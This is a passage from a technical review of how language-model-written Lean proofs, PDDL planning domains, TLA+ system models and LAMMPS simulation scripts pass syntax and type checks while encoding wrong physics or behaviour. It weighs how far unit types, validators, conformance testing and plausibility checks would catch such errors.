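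Notational collapse affects more than 75% of the quantum mechanics proofs. The other three kinds of drift are less tied to one field. Across the whole dataset, proof strategy substitution occurs in about 33% of the examples, and abstraction elevation and implicit premises occur in about 25% each. A proof can have several kinds of drift, and only 2% of the examples have implicit premises alone. Because notational collapse is so common in the quantum mechanics proofs, the first judge probably accepted a fair number of the affected proofs as having preserved the logic.

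Some of this drift was avoidable. Meadows and colleagues blame the lack of library support, which is a fair explanation for surface integrals. But Mathlib does have inner-product spaces, the general setting for quantum states, and the FormalPhysics proof of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle uses one. The models often used a worse type for |Ψ⟩ even though this one was available.

### Whether unit types would have caught the drift

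Meadows and colleagues didn't test unit types, so the answer here is an inference from their printed examples. It is almost entirely no.

With unit types, q in the potential energy theorem would be a charge and φ(r) an energy per charge, so both sides would be energies and the theorem would pass the check. In the Gauss theorem, V₂ would have to be a mass, and S and V₁ would have the dimension length cubed divided by time squared. Lean would then usefully reject a version that had lost the G or swapped V₁ and V₂, but it would accept the printed version. In general, a unit check can't detect that an integral has been replaced with a variable standing for its value, because the two have the same dimension.

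The number operator passes too, because pq and qp have the same dimension whether or not they are equal.

The quantum state is the only case where units might help. For a particle on a line, |Ψ(x)|² is a probability per unit of length, so Ψ(x) has the dimension length to the power −½. The state |Ψ⟩ has no dimension. If someone who had read the problem labelled the state as dimensionless and the answer as a probability per length, the version that collapses the state into a number would be a type error. But the model that collapses the state also labels the number, and z·z* and |z|² have the same dimension under any label.

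Ordinary types would help more. If q and p in the number operator theorem had the type of operators, the same right-hand side would give a true statement about operators, and anyone who added the premise qp − pq = i could derive the missing −½. This fix changes only one declaration, but Lean can't detect that it is needed, because the theorem is also well-formed and true for complex numbers.

### Two Higgs doublets and a false theorem

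A formalization that keeps the physical objects can reveal errors in the physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) found such an error while adding a seemingly routine result to Physlib, the community physics library.

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a field whose value at each point is a pair of complex numbers. A popular extension has two, Φ₁ and Φ₂. Their potential V gives the energy stored in the fields and has 14 real parameters. Physicists need to know which parameter values make V stable, meaning that it can't fall without limit. Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues gave a criterion in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (2006), which became a standard reference.

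Tooby-Smith's definitions follow the physics closely:

```
structure TwoHiggsDoublet where
  Φ1 : HiggsVec
  Φ2 : HiggsVec

def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

`HiggsVec` is the type of pairs of complex numbers, and another definition writes out `potential` term by term. Stability means that V never goes below some fixed number c, whatever values the two fields take.

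To simplify this, the 2006 paper writes the potential as

V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k)

where K₀ ≥ 0 measures the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they relate to each other. J₂ comes from the quadratic terms of V and J₄ from the quartic terms. The paper took stability to be equivalent to a simpler requirement, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C: for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

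Condition C ensures that V has a minimum for each k separately. Where J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, V is a parabola in K₀ with minimum value −J₂²/(4J₄). But stability requires a single lower bound c that holds for every k, and these minimum values may decrease without bound as k varies.

Tooby-Smith's counterexample is a potential with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only if k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be zero, so J₂ is zero and condition C holds. For k = (cos t, −sin t, 0) with a small angle t, the lowest value of V is about −100 when t is 0.1 and about −10,000 when t is 0.01. It keeps falling as t shrinks, so V is unstable. Tooby-Smith gives explicit fields that push V below any chosen c, and Lean has checked the proof.

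The corrected condition restores the single constant. J₄ must never be negative, and there must be one c such that J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative. Maniatis and colleagues have since added a condition of this form to their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith. The error has little practical effect because it concerns only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many authors look only at the quartic terms anyway.

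The definitions mattered because they made condition C something to prove. If a model had defined "stable" as condition C, or had taken the equivalence as a hypothesis (as the Gauss theorem does with the divergence theorem), the file would have compiled with the error hidden. Simplifying the fields could also have hidden it. The counterexample's potential is 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴, where Im is the imaginary part and Φ₁†Φ₂ is the inner product of the two fields. If the fields were real numbers, the first term would vanish and leave a fourth power, which is never negative. If they were single complex numbers, there would, by luck, still have been a counterexample.

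Units played no part in this. The parameters in Tooby-Smith's code are plain numbers, and a unit check would have accepted condition C, which only compares J₂ and J₄ with zero. AI also contributed little. Tooby-Smith mentions no extensive use of it, and gives this as another reason to trust that the formal statements have their intended meaning.

Tooby-Smith believed this was the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization, and worried about how many more there are, since this was among the first papers anyone had tried to formalize. There was at least one earlier case. In *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, Bordg, Lachnitt and He (2020) formalized a well-known 1999 letter on a quantum version of the prisoner's dilemma. The letter describes a "miracle move" that supposedly earns a quantum player at least 3 points against any classical opponent. At full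 entanglement the payoff is actually 3 − 2 sin θ, and the opponent can lower it to 1 through the choice of θ. A later review that repeated the claim gave the payoff with the wrong sign, as 3 + 2 sin θ. The letter's authors acknowledged the error and published an erratum.

Bordg and colleagues also show how to rule out a collapsed quantum state. Their definition requires a state of n qubits to be a matrix with one column, 2ⁿ rows and norm 1. Isabelle's type for it is "complex matrix", so the type checker would accept a matrix of the wrong size. Someone has to prove that a matrix meets the size and norm requirements before a theorem about states can be applied to it.

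A model that translates physics into Lean no longer has to invent such definitions. In the November talk *Physlib*, Tooby-Smith (2026) counts about 13,000 lines on quantum mechanics and 9,400 on electromagnetism, including Maxwell's equations, in the library of the same name. People review these for correct physics as well as correct mathematics. The FormalScience prompt asked only for Mathlib. A stricter prompt could require the theorem to use Physlib's definitions of the objects in the question, and a script could check that it does. The definitions would then come from people who weren't trying to make that particular theorem compile. A model could still use the right definitions and assume the answer as a hypothesis, so someone would still have to read the premises.

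## Text2World and SysMoBench: planning domains and system models written by language models

Two benchmarks require language models to write the world model themselves, which is harder than formalizing a textbook problem that is already fully stated. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can turn English descriptions into planning domains in PDDL. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can describe real software in TLA+, given its source code. PDDL has types for objects, TLA+ has no static types, and neither has physical units.

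Most of the serious errors passed the languages' own checkers. In a sample of 101 Text2World domains examined by hand, 89 were valid PDDL, but only 24 were correct. In SysMoBench, nearly all of recent models' files parse, but many describe software that behaves differently from the real system.

### Object types in a planning domain

A PDDL domain lists the types of objects in a small world, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions that change those facts. A program called a planner then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The following action, with shortened variable names, comes from a domain in which a robot named Robby carries balls between rooms:

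```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room ?g - gripper)
  :precondition (and (carry ?b ?g) (at-robby ?r))
  :effect (and (at ?b ?r) (free ?g) (not (carry ?b ?g))))
```

The words after the dashes are types. Because `at-robby` takes a room, a validator rejects `(at-robby ?b)`, where b is a ball.

Suppose a language model leaves out the precondition `(at-robby ?r)` from the drop action. The action still passes the type check because everything that remains has the right type, but Robby can now drop a ball into a room without being there. Moving a ball from the kitchen to the hall should take three actions: pick, move and drop. In the faulty domain it takes two, so a planner that prefers short plans will leave out the move and produce a valid plan that the robot can't carry out.

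A type check also can't detect when two arguments of the same type are swapped. In another domain, a robot cleans floor tiles, and `(up ?a ?b)` means that tile a is directly above tile b. If the two are reversed in the action for cleaning upwards, the robot cleans the tile below it, and the action still passes the type check.

PDDL authors can also leave out types. In one Text2World domain, about a robot that unlocks doors on a grid, `(key ?k)` is an ordinary fact meaning that `?k` is a key. If a model writes `(key-shape ?shape ?key)` with the arguments in the wrong order, the file still parses, but the robot can never unlock a door because no such fact is ever true. With declared types, the validator would report the mistake immediately.

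### Fuel and distance as plain numbers

PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language, added numeric variables. A delivery domain could use them like this:

```
(:functions (fuel ?v - truck) (burn-rate ?v - truck)
            (distance ?a ?b - place))
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - truck ?a ?b - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?a)
    (>= (fuel ?v) (* (burn-rate ?v) (distance ?a ?b))))
  :effect (and (at ?v ?b) (not (at ?v ?a))
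    (decrease (fuel ?v) (* (burn-rate ?v) (distance ?a ?b)))))
```

The validator checks that `fuel` is applied to a truck and `distance` to two places. The functions all return raw values, the lowest of the three levels of labelling described for "speed at most 30". If a model leaves out the burn rate and writes `(>= (fuel ?v) (distance ?a ?b))`, the condition compares litres with kilometres, and the validator still accepts the file.

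The numbers are in a separate problem file, which may have a different author. Suppose the burn rate is 0.3 litres per kilometre, and the problem file gives a distance of 100 because its author measured in miles. The planner calculates that the trip takes 30 litres, but it really takes about 48. A truck with 40 litres would run out of fuel after 83 miles. The validator wouldn't detect the error even if the variable were named `distance-km`.

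Language models have other difficulties with numeric planning. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair*, a 2026 workshop paper on generated problem files, found that models still struggled to match the reference on PDDL 2.1 problems, even when more of the files worked in practice.

### Valid domains and correct domains

Hu and colleagues started with 1,801 public PDDL files and kept 103 domains, two as worked examples and 101 as the test set. People wrote an English description of each domain that lists every predicate and action with its arguments but leaves out the preconditions and effects, which the model has to infer. In typed domains the description can also give the types, so the model only has to copy and follow them.

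The software library tarski parses and validates each generated domain. Hu and colleagues call the share that passes "executability", although this step doesn't run a planner. They then compare the valid domains with the reference, using an F1 score for each component. For preconditions, F1 combines the share of generated preconditions that are in the reference with the share of reference preconditions that the model generated. This measure is fairly lenient, since the faulty `drop` action scores 67% with one of the two correct preconditions and no wrong ones.

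DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the 16 models. On the first attempt, 72.3% of its domains were valid, and its precondition score was 57.6%. Llama-3.1-70B's output was on average 83.6% similar to the reference, character by character, but none of it was valid PDDL.

Hu and colleagues analyzed by hand the 101 domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with two worked examples in the prompt. Twelve failed validation. Of the 89 valid domains, 65 (73%) had semantic errors and 24 were correct.

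Few of the errors the validator reported were type errors in the narrow sense. Of 66 rejected files, including intermediate attempts at the same domain, 22 lacked the line that names the domain, 15 didn't declare a language feature they used, 12 referred to an undefined type, 9 referred to an undeclared constant, and only one had an argument of the wrong type.

The semantic errors were mostly omissions. Hu and colleagues recorded 91 differences from the references and classed 53 as incomplete modelling. Preconditions were deficient or incorrect in 27 cases and effects in 26, with some overlap. Another 16 cases had unnecessary preconditions or effects, and 13 contradicted the description. The remaining 9 differed in form but not in meaning, so the number of correct domains may be slightly higher than 24.

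The task is hard partly because the descriptions don't state the preconditions. When Hu and colleagues added them to the English text, GPT-4o's precondition score rose from 49.3% to 55.3%, but the share of its domains that passed the validator stayed at 60.4%.

Language models could not replace the people who examined the domains. When Hu and colleagues asked one whether generated domains contained semantic errors, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

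All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would do better. Syntax errors have become rarer, but syntactically valid output is still often wrong. *ALPSBench*, a 2026 benchmark with 24 new domains, tested nine models and found that most of the PDDL they wrote was syntactically valid and yielded executable plans, but few of the plans passed validation.

### Repair from validator messages

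Hu and colleagues also returned the validator's messages to the model and allowed up to three corrections. This raised both the share of valid domains and the precondition scores. The precondition scores never exceed the share of valid domains, so they appear to count an invalid domain as zero. If so, repairing a file raises the scores whenever it contains any correct preconditions.

If the scoring works that way, the average score of the repaired files can also be calculated from the published figures. For DeepSeek-R1, repair raised the valid share by 16.8 points and the precondition score by 7.4 points, so the repaired files averaged 7.4/16.8, or 44%. The files that were valid at the start averaged 57.6/72.3, or 80%. The last two columns of the table give the results of this calculation, and the others are from Text2World. All figures are percentages.

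| Model | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Precondition F1 at first | Precondition F1 after repair | F1 of files valid at first | F1 of repaired files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 89.1 | 57.6 | 65.0 | 80 | 44 |
| o3-mini | 54.5 | 84.2 | 36.8 | 50.4 | 68 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4 | 79.2 | 45.1 | 58.6 | 80 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 75.2 | 49.3 | 56.4 | 82 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 72.3 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 72 | 53 |
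| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 64.4 | 37.4 | 44.0 | 82 | 35 |

For every model, the repaired files were worse than those that were valid from the start. This is probably partly because harder domains are more likely to fail at first. But an error message such as "undefined constant" contains no information about a missing precondition, so there is no reason to expect the repair to add one. A repaired domain is still better than none, but it deserves less trust than one that needed no repair.

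Tests of behaviour give the model more feedback. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses one agent to search the web for missing background knowledge, another to write the domain, and two more to test it. One tester writes unit tests, and the other tries to carry out tasks in the simulated world. This can expose an unreachable goal or an action that is possible when it shouldn't be. The agents all ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

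With no feedback, 45.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's domains were valid and its precondition score was 33.9%. Validator messages raised these figures to 78.2% and 49.3%, and the full Agent2World system raised them to 93.1% and 63.7%. The most useful comparison is with a single-agent version that could search the web and run code. Of its domains, 79.2% were valid, nearly the same share as validator messages alone gave, but its precondition score was 60.1%, almost 11 points higher.

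Testing alone may not explain this gain, because web search may have supplied some of the missing rules. Many PDDL domains are online, although Hu, Xia and colleagues blocked some websites to prevent leaks. The same language model also writes both the domain and the tests, so it may not test for a precondition that it overlooked.

Training on successful repairs mostly taught a small language model to write valid files. Hu, Xia and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,526 recorded sessions that ended in a model that passed the tests. Within Agent2World, Llama's share of valid domains rose from 27.7% to 44.6%, but its precondition score rose only from 16.4% to 17.4%.

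### Running the model in place of type checking

TLA+ describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. Engineers at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use it to look for design errors in software in which many things happen at once. A spinlock, for example, lets only one thread of a program use a resource at a time, while the others keep trying. This is a simplified version of a model that Cheng and colleagues print:

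```
VARIABLES lock, pc
Init == lock = FALSE /\ pc = [t \in Threads |-> "idle"]
Acquire(t) == /\ pc[t] = "waiting" /\ lock = FALSE
              /\ lock' = TRUE  /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "locked"]
Unlock(t)  == /\ pc[t] = "locked"
              /\ lock' = FALSE /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "idle"]
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `pc` records what each thread is doing. Another action, not shown here, changes a thread from idle to waiting.

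The first line declares two variables but doesn't say what kind of values they hold. If a language model writes `lock' = "free"` in `Unlock`, the standard parser, SANY, accepts it. The error appears only when TLC, the most widely used TLA+ model checker, runs the specification, following every possible step from the initial state. After a thread has released the lock and another tries to acquire it, TLC has to compare the text "free" with FALSE, and stops with an error.

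TLC therefore catches some of the errors a type checker would, but it needs more computation to do so. A type checker reads each line once, whereas TLC has to reach a state in which the bad comparison takes place, and the number of states grows quickly. This small model has 20 reachable states with three threads and about 11.5 million with twenty. In practice, people check a few threads or a limited number of steps, so they can miss a type error in the code for a rare event.

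TLA+ authors usually compensate by writing a type invariant, a formula that TLC tests in every state it reaches:

`TypeOK == lock \in BOOLEAN /\ pc \in [Threads -> {"idle", "waiting", "locked"}]`

This catches `"free"` as soon as it is stored. It would also catch a spelling mistake such as `"lockd"` in `Acquire`, which is more dangerous because TLC compares two strings without raising an error. The usual safety property requires that at most one thread is `"locked"`. With the misspelling, no thread ever is, so the property holds in every state, even if two threads hold the lock at once. Another model checker, Apalache, has a static type checker for TLA+, but it requires added type annotations.

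SysMoBench uses TLC, and at least one of its prompts, for a system named Etcd, includes an instruction not to write any invariants. The prompt appears in *Review SysMoBench*, a blog post by a TLA+ practitioner. System models generated from this prompt therefore have no type invariant, and running them is their only type check.

Even a static type checker would miss some errors here. Etcd's servers keep their data consistent with an algorithm called Raft, which numbers both the periods of leadership (terms) and the entries in a log. Comparing a term with a log position is a mistake, like comparing litres with kilometres, but both are whole numbers, so the checker would accept the comparison unless the author defined separate types.

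### Comparing a model with the real system

SysMoBench covers eleven systems, from a 175-line queue to the 5,360 lines with which ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers, elects a leader. Each generated model goes through four phases:

- **Syntax:** SANY parses the file.
- **Runtime:** TLC runs the model, and the score is the share of its actions that TLC reaches without an error. This would expose the misspelled `"lockd"`, because `Unlock` could never happen.
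- **Conformance:** the real software runs and records what it does, and TLC tests whether the model allows the same behaviour.
- **Invariants:** TLC tests properties that experts wrote as templates, such as "at most one thread holds the lock". A language model fills in the variable names.

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues ran each language model five times per system, allowed three rounds of correction, and kept the best result. On the spinlock, all four language models scored at least 80% in every phase. On Etcd, when working directly from the code, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 produced output that failed to parse. Claude Sonnet 4's output parsed and scored 25% for runtime, 7.7% for conformance and 69.2% for invariants.

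Many of the syntax errors came from mixing in other notations. DeepSeek-R1 wrote ∩ and ∀ where TLA+ requires ASCII characters, and GPT-5 and Gemini mixed in Python. Many runtime failures came from constants missing from configuration files. Others were type errors, such as comparing incompatible values or applying set operations to a record. A static checker would have reported these type errors before the run.

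Claude's invariant score on Etcd looks good only because its system model does very little and so breaks few rules. Across the benchmark, the generated models violated 8.3% of safety properties, which forbid bad events, but 41.9% of liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning about time. They also found that structural errors often stopped a model from making progress, and a stopped system can indefinitely satisfy a safety property such as "at most one thread holds the lock".

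The team ran the benchmark again in 2026 with newer language models. According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, most of them score close to 100% on syntax and between 30% and 92% on runtime, but average only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

One of the article's examples is Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper's leader election. In the real code, each server stores one vote per sender, and a new vote replaces the old one. Claude's model adds each new vote to a set and keeps the old one, as many textbook models do, so a server can count votes that their senders have withdrawn. The model is internally consistent, so a type checker that inferred types from it would accept it. If the type had come from the Java code, which stores the votes in a map from senders to votes, adding a vote to a set would have been a type error.

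The same model has an unnecessary precondition that makes a server ignore any message from a later election round than its own. The real server advances its round number and then handles the message, as it does in every election. Both round numbers are whole numbers, so type checking could not catch this error.

### What the recorded behaviour can miss

In the conformance phase, the current version of SysMoBench splits each recording into single steps. Each step consists of an action and the states before and after it, and TLC checks whether the model's version of the action allows that step. This method finds both ZooKeeper errors and shows which action is wrong.

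Comparing a model with recorded executions doesn't reveal a missing precondition. If `Unlock` lacked the condition `pc[t] = "locked"`, it would still allow every recorded unlocking, since the thread held the lock each time. But it would also let an idle thread release a lock held by another thread. Only checking the invariants can reveal this error, when TLC reaches a state in which two threads are "locked". The faulty `drop` action in PDDL would pass a comparison with recordings of a real robot for the same reason.

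Recordings also cover only what the software happened to do. SIGOPS reports that in one run an action of a lock had no recorded steps because nothing had triggered it. *Review SysMoBench* points out that a model can pass every phase while the software has behaviours that nobody has recorded. A good model can also score badly on conformance. A blog review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) asks whether the score favours line-by-line translation over abstraction, which is the hardest part of writing TLA+. The worry is partly justified, since Cheng and colleagues say that a model coarser than the recordings may fail.

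This phase also costs far more than parsing. SysMoBench's *Usage* guide gives a cost of $1 to $4 for each language model and system. In two cases, adding a system took about four days of human work, mostly to make the software record its behaviour.

People also contribute a lot to the task itself. The Etcd prompt lists the actions to include, the actions to leave out and the rules that govern voting. *Review SysMoBench* argues that a person who could write such instructions would already have done most of the work.

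### Repair of system models

The benchmark's maintainers now repair generated files that fail the first two phases so that the later phases can evaluate them too. The repairs are small edits that aren't supposed to change what the model describes. The table shows scores from the SysMoBench leaderboard data, averaged over the eleven systems. The first two columns appear to describe the original files and the last two the repaired ones. One comment in the data file labels all its numbers as placeholders, but another identifies the results file they come from, and several match the SIGOPS article.

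| Language model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 92.4 | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 85.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 68.2 | 78.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6 | 30.0 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| Specula (agent with Claude Opus 4.7) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

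The eleven language models without an agent average 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants in this data, compared with 46% and 41% in the article. The scores probably differ because a file that doesn't run scores zero in the later phases until someone repairs it. If so, many of the rejected files described their systems fairly well and failed for trivial reasons. In the clearest case, GPT-5.2 had the lowest runtime score of the eleven, but after repair the system models it wrote satisfied more invariants than those written by GPT-5.4.

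Discarding every TLA+ file that fails to run would therefore lose a lot of good modelling. Repairing those files recovers it, but neither SANY nor a bare TLC run can detect the errors that remain, such as ZooKeeper's withdrawn votes.

Agents can correct many of those too. Specula, which the benchmark's team is developing, uses Claude Opus 4.7 to read the code, decide what to model and carry out the whole process. It gets full marks in all four phases on all eleven systems, while the same language model without the agent scores 66.7% on runtime and about 80% on invariants. Because the same people build the agent and the benchmark, results on systems they didn't choose would be stronger evidence. The current benchmark also can't measure further progress, since Specula already has a perfect score.

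## LAMMPS scripts: numbers without units in generated simulations

Many simulation programs, like PDDL, accept numbers without units. LAMMPS, a widely used program for molecular dynamics, calculates how atoms move under the forces between them. Its scripts give temperatures, lengths and speeds as numbers with no units attached. When language models wrote scripts for an impact at 2 km/s, they often entered a number that meant 200 km/s.

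### One command for every unit

These lines set part of such an impact up correctly:

```
units metal
lattice bcc 3.3
timestep 0.001
velocity projectile set 0 0 20 sum yes units box
```

The first line selects one of eight unit styles. According to the manual page for LAMMPS's *units command*, the style sets the units of every quantity in the script, the data file and the output. In the metal style, length is in ångströms (Å, 10⁻¹⁰ m), time in picoseconds (ps, 10⁻¹² s) and speed in Å/ps. The other lines therefore describe a time step of 0.001 ps, a projectile speed of 20 Å/ps and a niobium crystal whose cells repeat every 3.3 Å. One Å/ps is 10⁻¹⁰/10⁻¹² = 100 m/s, so the projectile moves at 2 km/s.

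If the first line were `units real`, which measures time in femtoseconds, the same 20 would mean 2,000 km/s. With `units si` it would mean 20 m/s, and the niobium cells would be 3.3 metres wide. A script with no `units` line defaults to the `lj` style, in which every quantity is a pure number.

LAMMPS interprets the 20 as a speed because of its position in the command, and the units style sets the unit to Å/ps. The script doesn't state which unit its author intended, so a unit check has nothing to compare Å/ps with.

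The one exception is potential files, which describe the forces between atoms. *document UNITS*, Kohlmeyer's change to the LAMMPS documentation, explains that the first line of such a file can name a unit style. LAMMPS stops with an error if that style differs from the script's, but does no check if the file names none. The check can catch a script that declares the wrong unit style, but not one that gives a wrong speed.

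### Three tasks and 240 scripts

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They first posted the study in March and extended it in May. There were three tasks:

- keep a small aluminium crystal at 300 K and 1 atm for 500 ps
- melt a nickel crystal by heating it from 300 K to 2500 K at 10 K per ps
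- fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s, across a gap of 1.5 nm

Each model wrote ten scripts per task. A program put every script into a standard form, without comments and with variables replaced by their values. A parser then checked the commands against a LAMMPS grammar. Next, LAMMPS ran the script with every run cut to ten time steps. If that failed, LAMMPS ran it again with a dummy potential that exerts no force, to test whether the original potential was the only problem. Finally, Holbrook and colleagues used a checklist of physical settings, such as crystal spacing, temperature, time step, heating rate and initial velocities, to check the scripts that ran.

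The table counts scripts out of 80 per task. "Ran" means that LAMMPS ran the script with its original potential.

| Task | Parsed | Ran | Fully correct | Correct share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at constant temperature | 76 | 61 | 58 | 95% |
| Melting nickel | 69 | 26 | 23 | 88% |
| Niobium impact | 48 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

A successful run was good evidence of a correct script in the two easier tasks, aluminium and nickel, but almost no evidence in the hardest, niobium. LAMMPS was about as good at stopping incorrect scripts in all three. It failed to run 19 of the 22 incorrect scripts for aluminium, 54 of the 57 for nickel and 69 of the 79 for niobium. In the formula used for ProofNet, q, the share of incorrect scripts that ran, stayed between 5% and 14%, while p, the share of scripts that were correct, fell from 73% to 1%. Because so few niobium scripts were correct,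 most of those that ran were incorrect, even though LAMMPS stopped 87% of the incorrect ones.

Experts checked the five older models' scripts by hand. For the three models from 2026, the counts come from an automatic version of the checklist that experts hadn't yet confirmed. Claude Opus 4.7 did best. All 20 of its scripts for the first two tasks were correct, but none of its ten impact scripts were. The only correct impact script came from GPT-5.

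### How the scripts failed

Holbrook and colleagues describe four mechanisms. The most common was choosing the wrong format for the potential, usually `eam` where the file required the closely related `eam/alloy`. Nearly a third of the older models' 150 scripts had this error. The task descriptions didn't name the format, so the models had to infer it.

Models also used generic values where they should have worked out specific ones. Some set the crystal spacing to 1 Å, far too small for any metal, and some time steps were wrong by orders of magnitude. Holbrook and colleagues also count the 2000 for the projectile's speed as a generic value.

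Several scripts also used invented LAMMPS syntax, `velocity ... add`, to add the impact speed to the atoms' thermal motion. The correct form is `velocity ... set` with `sum yes`. The parser is well suited to catching this error.

The most serious failures came from settings that had to be consistent with each other. The impact description gives the crystals' sizes in unit cells and the gap in nanometres, while LAMMPS's metal unit style uses ångströms. The description also specifies free boundaries along the direction of impact. LAMMPS can either let the box expand with the material or keep it fixed, and a fixed box needs enough empty space for fast atoms. Even if each command in a script is correct on its own, the target can be the wrong size or lie outside the box.

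Holbrook and colleagues then packaged the automatic stages as a tool that an agent could call while writing a script. Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did the three tasks once, and experts judged five of the six scripts fully correct, including Opus's impact script. Six runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents made few repairs, so the tool may not have caused much of the improvement.

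The sixth script, Sonnet's impact simulation, passed every automatic stage with a box 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script multiplied by niobium's crystal spacing, 3.3 ångströms, once too often. This was in effect a unit error, as Sonnet had probably converted the lengths to ångströms before LAMMPS did the same.

### From 2 km/s to 200 km/s

A model that writes 2000 for the impact speed of 2 km/s has converted it to metres per second, which would be right under `units si`. Under `units metal`, velocity is in units of 100 m/s, so 2000 means 200 km/s. The kinetic energy of each niobium atom is then 10,000 times too high, about 19,000 electronvolts instead of 1.9.

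Writing 20 isn't quite enough either. The manual page for LAMMPS's *velocity command* explains that `velocity ... set` by default reads speeds in crystal spacings per unit of time. Only the ending `units box` makes LAMMPS use the script's unit style. For niobium, the possible entries have these meanings:

| Entry | With `units box` | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 km/s | 6.6 km/s |
| 2000 | 200 km/s | 660 km/s |

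Holbrook and colleagues print the correct form of the command without `units box`, so a reader who filled in 20 would get 6.6 km/s. People make related mistakes with LAMMPS. In the forum thread *Could you tell me what distance units LAMMPS uses in pair_style*, a user who had learned about this default wrongly assumed that it also applied to distances in the potential.

The default also doesn't apply when the speed comes from a variable that LAMMPS evaluates. The command always reads such a speed in the script's unit style. Replacing the variable with its value, as the standardizing program is meant to do, could therefore change the speed by a factor of 3.3.

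The parser accepts 2000 because the command takes any number there, and LAMMPS has no maximum speed. The ten-step run is also too short to test the impact at 2 km/s, because the projectile moves only 0.02 Å in each 0.001 ps step and needs 750 steps to cross the gap. At 200 km/s, it moves 2 Å per step and reaches the target on the eighth step. The run might then crash, for example because atoms leave the box, but the error message would not identify the unit as the cause.

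### Three ways to catch the wrong speed

If LAMMPS required a unit after each number, a bare 2000 would be an error, and a model could copy "2 km/s" from the description and let LAMMPS convert it. This would also remove the confusion over crystal spacings. However, a model that wrote "2000 Å/ps" would still get 200 km/s, because the written unit would match the simulation's velocity unit.

Such labels don't require a new version of LAMMPS. The Python package polymerist already represents the LAMMPS unit styles with labelled quantities, and a program that generates scripts could use a similar table to turn 2 km/s into 20. The generated code then has to convert correctly. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (Stürmer, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of pipe networks in which every number had a unit, and asked for code that converts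 them for two simulators. The coding agent's test loop checked only that the code ran, so a wrong conversion could pass.

A plausible-range check needs no labels. A limit of 20 km/s on impact speeds would reject both entries of 2000, and a minimum crystal spacing of 2 Å would reject the placeholder of 1 Å. But 6.6 km/s is a reasonable speed for an impact experiment, so the check would miss a forgotten `units box`. It would probably miss Sonnet's box too, since crystals 7 and 22 nm wide are both ordinary. An expert also has to choose the limits for each kind of simulation.

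Restating the inputs in SI units would expose the most errors. Before the run, a tool would print the values LAMMPS is about to use, such as "projectile speed: 200,000 m/s". Anyone who compared this with the 2 km/s in the description would notice the error, and would also notice 6,600 m/s or a speed mislabelled as 2000 Å/ps. The restatement has to come from the program's own values, because the model would probably write 2,000 m/s, repeating the misreading that produced the script. But the tool rejects nothing itself, so a person or another program has to compare the values every time.

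Holbrook and colleagues propose monitoring the simulation's behaviour, including whether it conserves energy. This would probably expose a speed of 200 km/s, because the calculation becomes inaccurate when atoms move 2 Å in one step. It would not expose 6.6 km/s, because the simulation still conserves energy at that speed.

### How often generated code gets units wrong

Holbrook and colleagues say that models frequently wrote 2000, but don't count unit errors separately. Few studies of generated scientific code do.

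*Text2Model* (Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It asked models to describe 26 chemical reactors in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, and counted the errors by hand. A "wrong conversion" is a failed attempt to convert a given value to SI units. A "unit conflict" is an equation that mixes units, such as joules and calories. The last column is calculated from these counts.

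| Model | All errors | Wrong conversions | Unit conflicts | Unit errors as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 189 | 50 | 63 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 393 | 112 | 14 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on reactors | 155 | 41 | 0 | 26% |

These shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Rupprecht and colleagues deliberately varied the units in the descriptions. The models are also old. In four other cases, 6 of GPT-4o's 18 errors concerned units.

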